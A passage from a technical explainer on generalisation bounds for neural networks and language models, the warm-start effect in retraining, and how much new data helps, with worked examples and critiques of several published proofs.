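The CIFAR-10 network has only 9,946 weights. Random guessing has an error of 90% on this task, so the bound guarantees that the network has learned something, but the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues has a test error of 14%. A network with 315,722 weights did slightly worse, with a certified error of 75.8%. For still larger networks, García-Pérez and colleagues report vacuous bounds and a divergence of zero, so the optimiser left the posterior at the prior and the networks learned nothing. Any move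 away from the prior would have raised the bound, because the increase in divergence would have outweighed the reduction in training error.

The published version, *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor, 2026), presents these as the first bounds on the CIFAR-10 error rate that are not data-dependent. But in 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues had already certified an error of at most about 58% with a prior that used no CIFAR-10 images. They used a compression bound, training each network within a small random subspace so that a short list of coordinates determined all the weights, then rounding and compressing those coordinates. With a prior trained on part of the images, the bound fell to about 17%. Their bounds apply to a single network, the compressed one.

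In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) aim to bound the error of the trained network itself. They divide image space into 200 regions without using the network or its training set, count the training images in each region, and calculate an allowance from these counts. They apply the method to 30 networks trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet.

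| Network | Training error | Test error | Claimed upper limit, three ways of drawing the regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (V1) | 13.1% | 23.9% | 49.8%, 45.1%, 39.6% |
| ViT L 16 (V1), a vision transformer | 3.5% | 20.3% | 40.1%, 35.4%, 30.0% |

The theorem cannot be correct as stated. For every network, the allowance is 36.7, 32.0 or 26.5 percentage points, depending only on the regions. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to a training error of 4.8% on ImageNet images with random labels. Changing the labels does not change the counts, so the theorem would limit that network's test error to 41.5%. But every classifier has a test error of 99.9% on random labels with 1,000 classes.

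The proof is mistaken because it fixes the trained network and then treats the training images in each region as fresh draws, which is the same error as applying Hoeffding's inequality to a network's error on its own training data. The step would be valid for a network chosen without the images, but for such a network Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of about 0.1 percentage points on the same 1.28 million images. The limits in the table exceed the measured test errors, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

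### Documents, tokens and language models

Language models predict a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Their usual loss, measured in nats, is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Theorists therefore smooth the model by mixing its predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, uniform guessing has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 11 nats, so a bound above 11 is vacuous.

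Choosing n is harder for text than for images because the tokens of one document depend on each other, so they are not i.i.d. examples. If the documents are i.i.d., a standard compression bound applies with n equal to the number of documents. But Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A bound below 11 nats then requires compressing the model by a factor of more than 100, which ruins its predictions.

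The alternative is to count tokens and use a martingale inequality, as the gambler's argument did for successive messages. At each position in the training text, the next token has an expected loss given the actual text before it. The difference between this expected loss and the observed loss has mean zero whatever came before, so the running sum of the differences is a martingale even though the tokens depend on each other. The number of examples becomes the number of tokens D, which can be thousands of times larger.

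The guarantee is narrower in exchange. A bound over documents limits the loss on a new document from the same source, whereas a bound over tokens limits the loss on a newly drawn next token after a passage from the training text, which Finzi and colleagues call the tokenwise generalisation gap. The token bound does not directly limit the loss on new documents, although they find it intuitive that a model with a small gap will do well on those too.

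Their bound depends on the complexity C, which is the length of the compressed model in nats divided by the number of tokens, plus a negligible term for the failure probability. They store each parameter in b bits, so for N parameters C is about 0.693 × b × N/D. The expected loss of the smoothed and compressed model then exceeds the training loss of the original by at most

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the increase in training loss from compression

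where V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. They work through a typical case with 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes best use of a fixed computing budget. C is then about 1/9.

| Term | Approximate size in nats per token |
|---|---|
| Complexity times the loss of uniform guessing, C ln V | 1.22 |
| Smoothing, √(2C) | 0.47 |
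| Compression to 3 bits | 0.10 |
| Variation in the loss, Σ√C | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.8 |

The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound limits the expected loss to about 3.8, which is well below 11 and therefore not vacuous. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of 14%, and 3.8 nats corresponds to 2%. The actual gap between training and expected loss is far smaller than 1.8 nats. Finzi and colleagues describe it as extremely small compared with the rest of the loss for models that see their data about once. The bound is therefore a poor estimate of the gap, and it covers the smoothed and compressed copy, not the model that people use.

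If D doubles and the model stays the same size, C halves and the total falls by 0.75 nats, from 1.8 to about 1.1. This fall comes from the formula alone and does not estimate the improvement in test loss. Developers usually make the model larger as they collect more text, which keeps N/D constant, so the two largest terms stay the same for a fixed number of bits. In experiments with the Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion parameters), Finzi and colleagues found that the remaining terms shrink as models grow, because the loss varies less and compression harms performance less.

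### Requential coding

A network with a billion parameters needs a large file even at 3 or 4 bits per parameter, although it contains little information if it trained on only a few examples. An older approach, prequential coding, encodes the training data instead, since anyone who has the data and the training program can rebuild the model. This code is also long, because it has to reproduce every unpredictable detail of the text.

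*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by describing a training run on text that the model generated itself. The method uses a teacher model, trained on the real data, and a student model, which is the one to be described. Each training step works as follows.

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate training batches, using a random-number generator with a known seed. Anyone with a copy of the student and the seed can generate the same list.
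2. An acceptance rule picks one candidate in such a way that the accepted batch has the same distribution as text from the teacher.
3. The code records only the number of the accepted candidate. This takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, plus a small overhead, so it costs little when the two models already agree.
4. The student trains on the accepted batch, and the next step begins.

A decoder can rebuild the student without the teacher or the real data. It starts from the same initial weights, regenerates each accepted batch from its number and repeats the training. The code length depends on how much the teacher's predictions differed from the student's during training, not on the number of parameters or the unpredictability of the text.

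Qiu and colleagues report code lengths of about 1 bit per parameter for language models with 20 training tokens per parameter. At 1 bit per parameter and Σ = 0.1, the first three terms in the formula of Finzi and colleagues total about 0.7 nats per token, compared with about 2.1 at 4 bits per parameter. The code length per parameter also falls as a power of model size, which is not possible with the simple quantised codes. C and the bound therefore shrink even when parameters and data grow in proportion. If the trend continues, the certified gap approaches zero.

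When data stop accumulating and the model trains repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss keeps falling, but the same code grows faster, and the best bound comes after about one pass through the data. The code can only grow during training, even if the model later forgets some of what it learned. Qiu and colleagues suggest shortening it by removing the forgotten information.

The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher trained on the real data, so a developer who wants a guarantee for an existing model must first distil it into a student that imitates it. The bound requires only the length of the code, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training to calculate. Producing the code itself could take far longer, because the time to find an acceptable candidate grows exponentially with the divergence.

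### An earlier model as the prior

The bounds so far use a prior chosen without the data, such as one centred on the random starting weights, so the complexity term covers everything the model learned. When data accumulate, the company can instead centre the prior on the weights of the model trained on January's messages. That model has already learned most of what February's model will learn, so the divergence is much smaller.

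The second step of the PAC-Bayes proof requires a prior that does not depend on the sample used in the bound. If the prior comes from January's messages, the bound has to use the training error on February's 10,000 messages alone. The bound still covers February's model, even though that model was trained on all 20,000 messages. The simpler form of the bound gives the following allowances at δ = 0.05.

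| Prior | Messages in the bound | Divergence in nats | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before any data | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0.354 |
| January's model | 10,000 | 500 | 0.159 |
| January's model | 10,000 | 50 | 0.054 |
| January's model | 10,000 | close to 0 | 0.020 |

A divergence of 50 nats is plausible only if training changes the weights only slightly. In a network with a million weights, that divergence allows each weight to move by about 0.01σ. The time-uniform versions of these bounds hold for every retraining and are only slightly looser.

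An earlier model can also be the reference point of a compression bound. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* starts from existing language models that judge whether a text is safe. Fine-tuning adjusts only a few numbers per layer, and because the original model is fixed, the code describes only these adjustments. In one case, with 32 layers and one 2-bit number per layer, the description takes 80 bits, including a shared scale factor. On 300,567 examples, the certified error of the best such judges was between 16.9% and 22.6%. The adjustments from ordinary LoRA fine-tuning took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe, and the resulting bounds were vacuous even with that much data.

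The best degree of compression depends on n. With 792 or 1,344 examples, the judges had the tightest bounds at 2 bits per number. With 28,984 or more, 4 bits gave tighter bounds, because the shorter description at 2 bits no longer made up for the larger rounding errors. A company with accumulating data would therefore need to revisit this choice as n grows, and the bound still holds if the description length includes a few extra bits to record which option it picked.

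Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply the same idea to language models with billions of parameters that learn from automatic checks of their answers, for example in mathematics or programming. They first train a large adjustment to the model without limiting its size, then train a much smaller one to imitate it, and compress the smaller one. The bound remains valid because it depends on the final description, not on how they found it. The guaranteed accuracy is 6% to 11% below the measured accuracy of the model with the smaller adjustment, which retains 84% to 97% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning.

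### Recursive PAC-Bayes

With a prior from the previous month, a smaller share of the data is left for estimating the error as batches accumulate. After twelve months, the bound for December's model with a prior from November uses only the last 10,000 of 120,000 messages for this estimate, while the earlier messages shape the prior.

Yi-Shan Wu and colleagues addressed this in *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024). Let π₁ and π₂ be the distributions over models after January and February. Then

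R(π₂) = [ R(π₂) − ½ R(π₁) ] + ½ R(π₁)

The company bounds the bracketed term on February's batch, with π₁ as the prior. It bounds R(π₁) on both batches, with a prior fixed before any data. In March it splits R(π₃) in the same way, and so on. Each month halves the weight of the older bounds, so by December the bound for January's model has a weight of only 1/2,048. Other factors below 1 also work in place of ½.

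The split helps only if consecutive models make mostly the same mistakes. The bracketed quantity then varies less from message to message than the loss itself, which tightens a bound that takes variance into account. A bound that uses only the range would become looser, because the bracketed quantity has a range of 1.5, while the loss has a range of 1.

With a factor of 1, the bracket becomes R(π₂) − R(π₁), the negative of the gain from new data. PAC-Bayes can therefore bound the gain from retraining without waiting for March's messages. But bounding a difference between two losses doubles the allowances in the table above. At a divergence of 50 nats, February's models must beat January's by 10.8 percentage points on February's batch for the simple bound to certify any improvement. A smaller divergence lowers that threshold, but never below 4.1 points, and there is little improvement to certify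 between two nearly identical distributions.

### Comparison with held-out data

PAC-Bayes with a data-dependent prior splits the data much as a held-out test does, using one part to train the prior and the other to estimate the error. If the posterior equals the prior, the bound is a held-out test of January's models with a slightly larger allowance, 0.020 instead of Hoeffding's 0.012. Unlike the held-out test, PAC-Bayes lets the company continue training on the second part and still have a valid bound.

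Researchers disagree about how useful data-dependent priors are. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) trained priors on 50% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 images for networks of up to 15 layers. Training the posterior on top of a prior from half of the images lowered the test error by about 2 percentage points in one case, and the certificates were non-vacuous and tight. García-Pérez and colleagues see a negligible divergence between posterior and prior in the same results, and no better performance. They conclude that on harder tasks the method amounts to a train-test split with extra complexity, and therefore leave data-dependent priors out of their own experiments.

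For a judge model with an 80-bit adjustment and 300,567 examples, the compression bound allows about 1.1 points above the training error. Holding out a tenth of the examples would give an allowance of roughly 0.7 points for any model, including one fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA. On this dataset, LoRA's test error was between 2.1 and 6.7 points lower than that of the compressed judges. With only 792 examples, the compression bound allows up to 21 points, compared with about 10 for holding out a fifth of them. Holding out data gives the tighter guarantee in both cases but leaves fewer examples for training.

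Description length also helps explain how often a held-out set can be reused. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let an AI agent develop a series of classifiers and test them on the same validation set. After each test, the agent learned only whether the new classifier beat the best one so far. The final classifier therefore depends on the validation data only through a short list of yes/no answers, and a union bound over all possible lists covers every classifier the agent could have reached. With 5,000 validation examples, at most 50 tests and at most seven improvements, the bound's margin of error is 2.4 points for the first classifier and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. The margin grows with each improvement, but far more slowly than the rule of using a validation set only once would suggest.

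## Continuing from old weights or training from scratch

When February's messages arrive, the company can retrain its network from random weights or continue from January's weights, which is called a warm start. Either method may produce a network that classifies all 20,000 messages correctly. If both do, the finite-class, VC and Rademacher bounds give the two networks the same limit on test error, because the networks belong to the same class and have the same training error and sample size. Their actual test errors can still differ by several percentage points.

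### The warm-start effect

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, measured the difference on CIFAR-10. They held out a random third of the images for testing and split the rest randomly into two halves. They trained one model on the first half until it converged, then continued training it on both halves. They trained another from random weights on both halves. They used an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18), a plain three-layer network, and logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smooth loss. The optimiser was either stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight.

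| Model and optimiser | Test error, half the data | Test error, all data from scratch | Test error, all data after warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 58.3% | 43.8% | 48.3% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 29.5% | 22.0% | 25.6% |
| Plain network, Adam | 64.0% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 62.1% | 59.5% | 60.4% |

With Adam, adding the second half of the data lowered the ResNet's test error by 7.5 points when training started from scratch, but by only 3.9 points after a warm start, although both ResNets fitted their training images perfectly. For the plain network, the warm start removed almost all of the gain.

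Continuing from old weights did little harm to logistic regression because its loss is convex, so training approaches the same minimum loss from any starting point. A neural network's loss has many minima, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches.

The gap between the ResNets widened when images arrived 1,000 at a time, and it was larger when the first portion of the data was smaller. Penalties on large weights and two other forms of regularisation did not close it. Some combinations of learning rate (the size of each training step) and batch size closed it, but those warm starts took about as long as training from scratch.

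### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams proposed changing the old weights before training resumes:

new starting weight = λ × old weight + random noise

where λ is between 0 and 1 and the noise is small. With λ = 1 and no noise this is an ordinary warm start, and with λ = 0 it is a fresh start. In the experiment with batches of 1,000 images, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as training from scratch and took much less time.

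The method addresses an imbalance between old and new examples. A network that already classifies January's messages with high confidence gets almost no gradient from them, so February's messages dominate the updates. Suppose a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms scores "complaint" 10 points above "other mail" for an old message, which gives the wrong label a probability of about 0.00005. Multiplying all the weights by 0.6 reduces the difference in scores to 10 × 0.6³ = 2.16. The predicted label stays the same, but the probability of the wrong label rises to 0.10, and the gradient of the message's loss with respect to the score grows about 2,000-fold.

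Noise alone is a poor substitute for training from scratch. In one of Ash and Adams's tests, the largest amount of noise brought a warm-started ResNet within 0.8 points of the accuracy of a ResNet trained from scratch, but training took 165 minutes instead of 34.

### Memorised noise

*DASH* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the effect when the data distribution stays the same. In its simplified model, each example contains features shared with other examples of its class, plus noise that occurs only once. A complaint might contain the phrase "still waiting", which is a feature of its class, and an order number, which is noise.

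1. The network looks for the most common unlearned feature among the unsolved examples, and learns it if at least γ of them contain it.
2. An example counts as solved once the network has learned enough of its features. It then has no further influence on training.
3. When no remaining feature is common enough, the network memorises the noise in each unsolved example. Those examples also stop influencing training.

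Suppose γ is 50 and "still waiting" appears in 30 unsolved messages each month. In January, the network cannot learn the phrase, so it memorises the 30 messages. After a warm start in February, January's messages are already solved, so the network again has only 30 unsolved examples and memorises them too. A network trained from scratch in February has all 60 unsolved examples and learns the phrase.

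Shin and colleagues prove that if every batch has the same mix of features, a warm-started network never learns a feature it missed in the first batch. The proof makes no assumption about the hypothesis class. The conclusion is too strong for real networks, since the ResNet above improved after a warm start. In a simulation where they drew each example's features at random, the warm-started model improved gradually but stayed behind the model trained from scratch.

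Shin and colleagues found some direct support for the mechanism. When they stopped the first phase of training on CIFAR-10 at different points, the warm start did no harm if training accuracy was still below about 50%. On ImageNet, 30 passes through the first half of the data did no harm, but damage appeared beyond about 50. Ash and Adams, however, found some damage after only a few passes. The mechanism also fits a 2020 result by Maximilian Igl and colleagues, in which training first on random labels did less harm than training first on a small, correctly labelled subset. Once the labels are corrected, the network's predictions on the memorised examples are wrong, so those examples influence training again.

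The remedy, called DASH (direction-aware shrinking), shrinks each neuron's weights by a separate factor. If the weights already point in the direction that training on all the data would now push them, DASH treats them as having learned a feature and shrinks them little. Otherwise it shrinks them strongly, but never multiplies them by less than a fixed minimum factor.

### When the effect disappears

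The first experiments used a plain training procedure. Practitioners usually add data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped or mirrored copies of the images, and a learning rate that starts high and falls in steps. Shin and colleagues tested ResNet-18 with both the plain and the standard procedure, adding the training images in 50 equal batches. The standard procedure in the table combines augmentation, weight decay and a learning rate that returns to its high initial value when each batch is added.

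| Starting weights | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.7% | 5.3% | 64.5% | 24.0% |
| Warm start | 36.5% | 5.7% | 74.9% | 25.9% |
| Shrink and perturb | 18.8% | 5.9% | 49.9% | 27.0% |
| DASH | 15.9% | 5.8% | 42.0% | 25.2% |

The figures are test errors after the last batch. With standard training, the warm start's disadvantage on CIFAR-10 falls from 3.8 points to 0.4, about the same as the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 the disadvantage falls from 10.4 points to 1.9, still far more than that variation. The large advantage of DASH and shrink and perturb over training from scratch also disappears, so the weakness of the plain procedure accounted for much of it.

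*Revisiting Warm-Start Training* (2025) goes further and reports that warm starts do not harm generalisation under standard training schemes. Its experiments include training from scratch, fine-tuning and the training of foundation models (large models that serve many purposes). The CIFAR-100 result shows that this conclusion does not hold in every setting.

Shen, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Step Out and Seek Around*, tested a longer sequence on a larger dataset. They randomly split ImageNet into ten equal parts and trained a ResNet-50 on one part, then two, and so on, with the same training recipe at every stage.

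| Parts of ImageNet | Test error, from scratch | Test error, warm start | Test error, shrink and perturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.9% | 40.0% | 38.4% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 34.7% | 33.0% |
| 5 | 28.1% | 28.5% | 27.3% |
| 7 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 24.5% |
| 8 | 24.0% | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| 10 | 22.7% | 22.4% | 22.2% |

The warm start trails until the seventh stage and leads slightly from the eighth. Its final lead of 0.3 points may come partly from extra computation. If every stage makes the same number of passes through its data, the warm-started network has taken 5.5 times as many training steps by the end as a network trained from scratch at stage ten. The new data also fall from half of the training set at the second stage to a tenth at the last, so the network has less to relearn.

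Differences in learning rate probably account for much of the disagreement between studies. Ash and Adams used a constant rate of 0.001 in their main comparison. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, started a ResNet-18 at 0.1 and lowered the rate by 3% after each pass through the data. A warm start from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images hurt final accuracy if the rate kept falling when the full dataset arrived, but resetting the rate to 0.1 removed the gap.

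The size of the weights also matters. In many networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing between layers, multiplying the weights by a constant does not change the output. For gradient descent, the effective learning rate is then the nominal rate divided by the squared length of the weight vector, so if the weights double in length during January's training, February's steps have a quarter of the effect. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, prevented this growth by rescaling the weights during training. When they also raised the learning rate again, final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the same whether the first phase had used 10%, 50% or all of the images. Raising the rate without rescaling worked less well. Pawlak used weight decay, which also limits growth, and this may be why a higher rate was enough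 in his experiment.

Regularisation has had mixed results in closing the gap between warm-started networks and those trained from scratch. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used a harsh test in which the first phase had only 10% of the images, half of them with random labels. Data augmentation closed most of the gap but not all of it. In *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025), a ResNet-18 was first trained on 10% of the data. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised accuracy by 10.9 points after a warm start and 10.1 points from scratch, so it improved both networks but did not close the gap. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports that, with penalties on the weights, most small warm-started networks outperformed those trained from scratch, but the penalties did not help VGG-16, a larger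 network.

### Consequences for bounds

The warm-start effect is consistent with the class-based bounds, since an upper limit can hold for two models with different test errors, but it limits how tight those bounds can be. In the plain experiments of Shin and colleagues on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 image classes, both networks were trained until they classified 99.9% of the training images correctly. The test error was 74.3% for the network trained from scratch and 90.4% for the warm-started one. A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, the training error and n must allow for the 90.4%, so it overestimates the test error of the network trained from scratch by at least 16 points, however much the proof is improved. Such a bound also falls by the same amount from one month to the next for both procedures, even when the new data reduce one procedure's test error by twice as much.

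*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) argues that a useful complexity measure should explain why one architecture can generalise well with real labels and also fit random ones. Comparing warm starts with training from scratch is a similar test, except that the labels are correct in both cases.

Norm-based bounds depend on the trained weights, so they can give the two networks different values. It is unclear whether the network that generalises better would get the lower bound. Lee and colleagues compared test accuracy after warm starts with the size of the weights, the share of active units and the rank of the features, and found that none of them correlated consistently with accuracy. These measures are not complete bounds, but norm-based bounds are built mainly from weight size.

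Bounds based on the distance from a reference point could rank networks in the wrong order. Ash and Adams found that the most accurate warm-started ResNets had final weights that barely correlated with their starting weights, while those that stayed close to January's model did worse. A PAC-Bayes bound with January's model as the prior gives the smallest complexity penalty to networks that stay close to January's weights, although a network trained from scratch may be more accurate.

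Another family of bounds depends on the stability of the training procedure. Suppose that replacing one training example never changes the trained model's loss on any input by more than β. Then the expected generalisation gap is also at most β, because a new message and a training message differ only in whether the model trained on them, and swapping one for the other changes the loss by at most β. This simple version of the bound can become vacuous when a network memorises examples. The network may classify an unusual message correctly only because that message is in its training set, so replacing the message can change the loss on it from 0 to 1, which makes β equal to 1.

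Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive a generalisation bound that depends on where training starts, so it could distinguish a warm start from a fresh one. For convex losses, the bound depends on the test error at the starting point. A good starting point therefore improves it, which is consistent with the small effect on logistic regression. For other losses, including those of neural networks, the bound depends strongly on the expected curvature of the loss around the starting point.

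The stability bound is hard to apply to the company's network for two reasons. First, *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) lists the assumption of a single pass over the data as a serious limitation of data-dependent stability bounds, although some later work covers several passes. Ash and Adams trained for 350 passes in each phase of one experiment. Second, the swapping argument requires starting weights that stay the same when one message in February's training set changes, but January's weights depend on half of those messages.

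A held-out test avoids both difficulties, and 10,000 fresh examples are enough to detect a 3.6-point gap like the one between the two ResNets trained with Adam.

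## Estimating what the next batch of data will bring

A test on fresh messages can show how much retraining helped, but only after the company has paid for it. To plan ahead, the company must estimate the gain before it trains the new model. Regol and colleagues use such an estimate to bound how often retraining can be worthwhile.

### A limit on the number of retrainings

Suppose that the company can retrain on any of T dates. Retraining costs c, each mistake costs e, and the classifier handles N messages between one date and the next. The relative cost of retraining is α = c/(eN). Divided by eN, the total cost of a schedule is

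α × (number of retrainings) + (sum over the T periods of the test error of the model in use)

If retraining costs 2,000 euros, each misfiled message costs 1 euro and 200,000 messages arrive each month, then α is 0.01. Retraining pays for itself in this case if it lowers the test error by one percentage point for one month, or by 0.1 points for ten months.

Let L be a limit on how much the expected test error can change from one batch to the next. Regol and colleagues state that the best schedule contains at most

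T − √(α/L)

retrainings. Their proof compares the best schedule with r retrainings to the best one with r + 1. The last model in the longer schedule serves for at most T − r periods. It has seen at most T − r more batches than the model before it, and each batch is worth at most L. The extra retraining therefore saves at most L(T − r)², and it is not worthwhile if this is less than α.

The last step of the published proof contains an error. If the best schedule has r* retrainings, the proof should compare r* − 1 retrainings with r*. This gives α ≤ L(T − r* + 1)², so the limit on r* should be T + 1 − √(α/L). With a single date and α = 0.9L, the published limit is 0.05, which rules out retraining, although one retraining would save L at a cost of 0.9L.

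For twelve monthly dates and α = 0.01, the corrected rule excludes nothing unless L is below one percentage point. L must be below 0.028 percentage points to cut the number of retrainings to six.

### The largest gain that the theory allows

Classical theory does supply a valid L, because the gain from retraining is at most the excess risk of the earlier model. For a finite class, Li, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework*, use the standard form

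excess risk ≤ √( 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / n )

which is exactly twice the two-sided uniform bound, √(ln(2|H|/δ)/(2n)).

For the linear classifier with 11 parameters of 32 bits, the slightly sharper version of the bound from the section on PAC learning limits the excess risk to 12.5 percentage points at 10,000 messages and about 4.0 at 100,000. L is an average over possible samples, so a bound that fails with probability δ needs up to δ added to it. Even without this addition, a limit of 4.0 points does not rule out any of the twelve retrainings.

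A better proof would solve only part of the problem. Suppose that somebody knew the excess risk exactly, and that it equalled C/√n for some constant C. A batch of Δ new examples would then bring a gain of

C/√n − C/√(n + Δ) ≈ (C/√n) × Δ/(2n)

The excess risk is therefore about 2n/Δ times the gain. For n = 100,000 and Δ = 10,000, the approximation gives 20, and the exact ratio is about 21. The excess risk includes all the improvement that unlimited data could still bring, whereas the company is asking about one month's batch.

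With equal monthly batches, the ratio of the excess-risk limit to the amount it falls with the next batch is 3.4 after the first month. It grows by about 2 each month and reaches about 120 after five years. If the 4.0-point limit at 100,000 messages were the exact excess risk, the next batch would lower that risk by only about 0.18 points. If the excess risk fell as 1/n, the ratio of the risk to its next drop would still be 11 at that size.

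### Subtracting one upper bound from another

In an appendix, Regol and colleagues suggest a different approximation. They subtract an upper bound on the test error at the larger sample size from the upper bound at the smaller one. The bounds come from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which studies how many examples a classifier needs to withstand deliberate changes to its inputs.

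The data in this case follow a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x has d features. Its mean is yθ, where θ is a fixed vector of length √d, and each feature has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results to get a weight vector w, and classifies new inputs by the sign of w · x. Schmidt and colleagues prove that its test error is at most

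exp( −(2√n − 1)² d / (2(2√n + 4σ)² σ²) )

with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−d/(8(σ² + 1))). For d = 3,000 and σ = 10, this probability is about 95%.

Because the distribution is known, we can compare the bound with the actual test error. For a new example, the number y(w · x) is normal with mean w · θ and standard deviation σ|w|, and the classifier errs when it is negative. The test error is therefore Φ(−w · θ/(σ|w|)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z. The vector w equals θ plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n in each feature, so in high dimensions w · θ is close to d and |w|² is close to d(1 + σ²/n). This gives

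test error ≈ Φ( −√d / (σ√(1 + σ²/n)) )

The formula is approximate because w · θ varies between samples, with a standard deviation of about 13% of its mean at n = 2 and 4% at n = 20.

| Examples | Fall in the upper bound | Approximate fall in the test error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.147 | 0.037 |
| 100 to 200 | 0.131 | 0.00005 |

The difference between the bounds is half the gain in the first row, four times the gain in the second and about 2,600 times the gain in the third. Each bound equals the test error plus slack, so the difference between two bounds is the gain plus the decrease in slack, which the theorem does not limit. The slack grows by 0.04 from 2 to 4 examples and shrinks by 0.11 from 10 to 20. The bound first falls below 50% at 38 examples, when the test error is already about 0.2%.

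The first row shows how the error could mislead a company. Suppose it has one date to retrain, α is 0.06, and a new batch would increase its sample from 2 examples to 4. With L = 0.040, the corrected rule allows 0.78 retrainings, so the company keeps its old model. Retraining would have saved 0.080 at a cost of 0.06.

### When more data make a model worse

An upper limit on the gain from new data does not guarantee a gain, and the expected test error can rise as data accumulate. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, call a learner monotone if one more training example never raises its expected test error. They prove that linear models without an intercept can fail to be monotone at any sample size when they minimise the squared, absolute or hinge loss (the loss that support vector machines use).

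One of their examples has a single feature x and a single weight h. The prediction is hx, and the correct output is always 1. Almost every data point has x = 0.1, but one in 100,000 has x = 1. If the sample contains only common points, the learner chooses h = 10, which predicts them perfectly. A single rare point pulls h down and makes the predictions for the common points worse. As the sample grows, it is more likely to include a rare point, but that point has less influence on h. The expected squared error, calculated from their set-up, first rises and then falls.

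| Examples n | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00082 |
| 10 | 0.00088 |
| 100 | 0.00101 |
| 1,000 | 0.00088 |
| 10,000 | 0.00082 |

Up to about 100 examples, the chance of drawing a rare example grows faster than its effect shrinks. A learner that recovered faster from a rare example would not have this problem.

With the absolute loss, the curve is jagged. In another of their examples, the same two kinds of input occur, but 10% of examples have x = 1. The learner chooses h = 1 if at least 1/11 of the training examples have x = 1, and otherwise h = 10. One such example is enough at n = 11, but the learner needs two at n = 12, so the expected loss jumps from 0.838 to 0.869. It jumps again between 22 and 23 examples. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) notes that later work proved that such a curve never stops going up and down as n grows.

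Peaking and dipping are two older kinds of non-monotone curve. In peaking, also called double descent, the test error rises as the number of examples approaches the number of parameters, then falls again. In dipping, a classifier reaches its lowest error rate at a finite sample size, because no model in its class is perfect and training minimises a different loss from the one the company cares about. Neither explains the examples above, which have a single parameter and use the same loss for training and testing.

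Li and colleagues claim that a deterministic learner that minimises training error is monotone if its class is finite or has finite VC dimension. Their proof concerns the distribution of errors implied by the PAC bound, which improves steadily with n, but the actual error may not. Suppose the class contains only two rules, "file everything as a complaint" and "file everything as other mail", 60% of messages are complaints, and the learner files everything as other mail after a tie. Its expected error rate is 48.0% after one message, 52.8% after two, 47.0% after three and 50.5% after four. Every step from an odd to an even number of messages raises the error, although the rise shrinks towards zero.

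Loog and colleagues also explain why a learner can be monotone even when its hypothesis class is not PAC learnable. A learner that memorises labels and gives a default answer for unseen inputs is monotone under the zero-one loss for every distribution, although its class has infinite VC dimension. Seldin's student numbers are an example.

Regularisation does not reliably make learning curves monotone. In one of Loog and colleagues' examples, a small penalty on the weight made a monotone learner non-monotone. But *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) cites Preetum Nakkiran's result that choosing the best penalty at each sample size guarantees monotone curves in certain settings.

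Other researchers have modified the learner itself. In 1996 Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi conjectured that no learner could be monotone for every distribution and still approach the best possible error. Vladimir Pestov disproved this in 2021 with a learner that does both. *Monotone Learning* (2022), by Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, then showed that every learnable class has a monotone PAC learner. *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020) presents an algorithm that is monotone with high probability under weak assumptions. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) adds a wrapper procedure with a hypothesis test to an existing learner, and proves that the resulting learning curve is monotone with high probability. The company can apply the same idea by replacing its old model only when the new one beats it by a clear margin on fresh messages.

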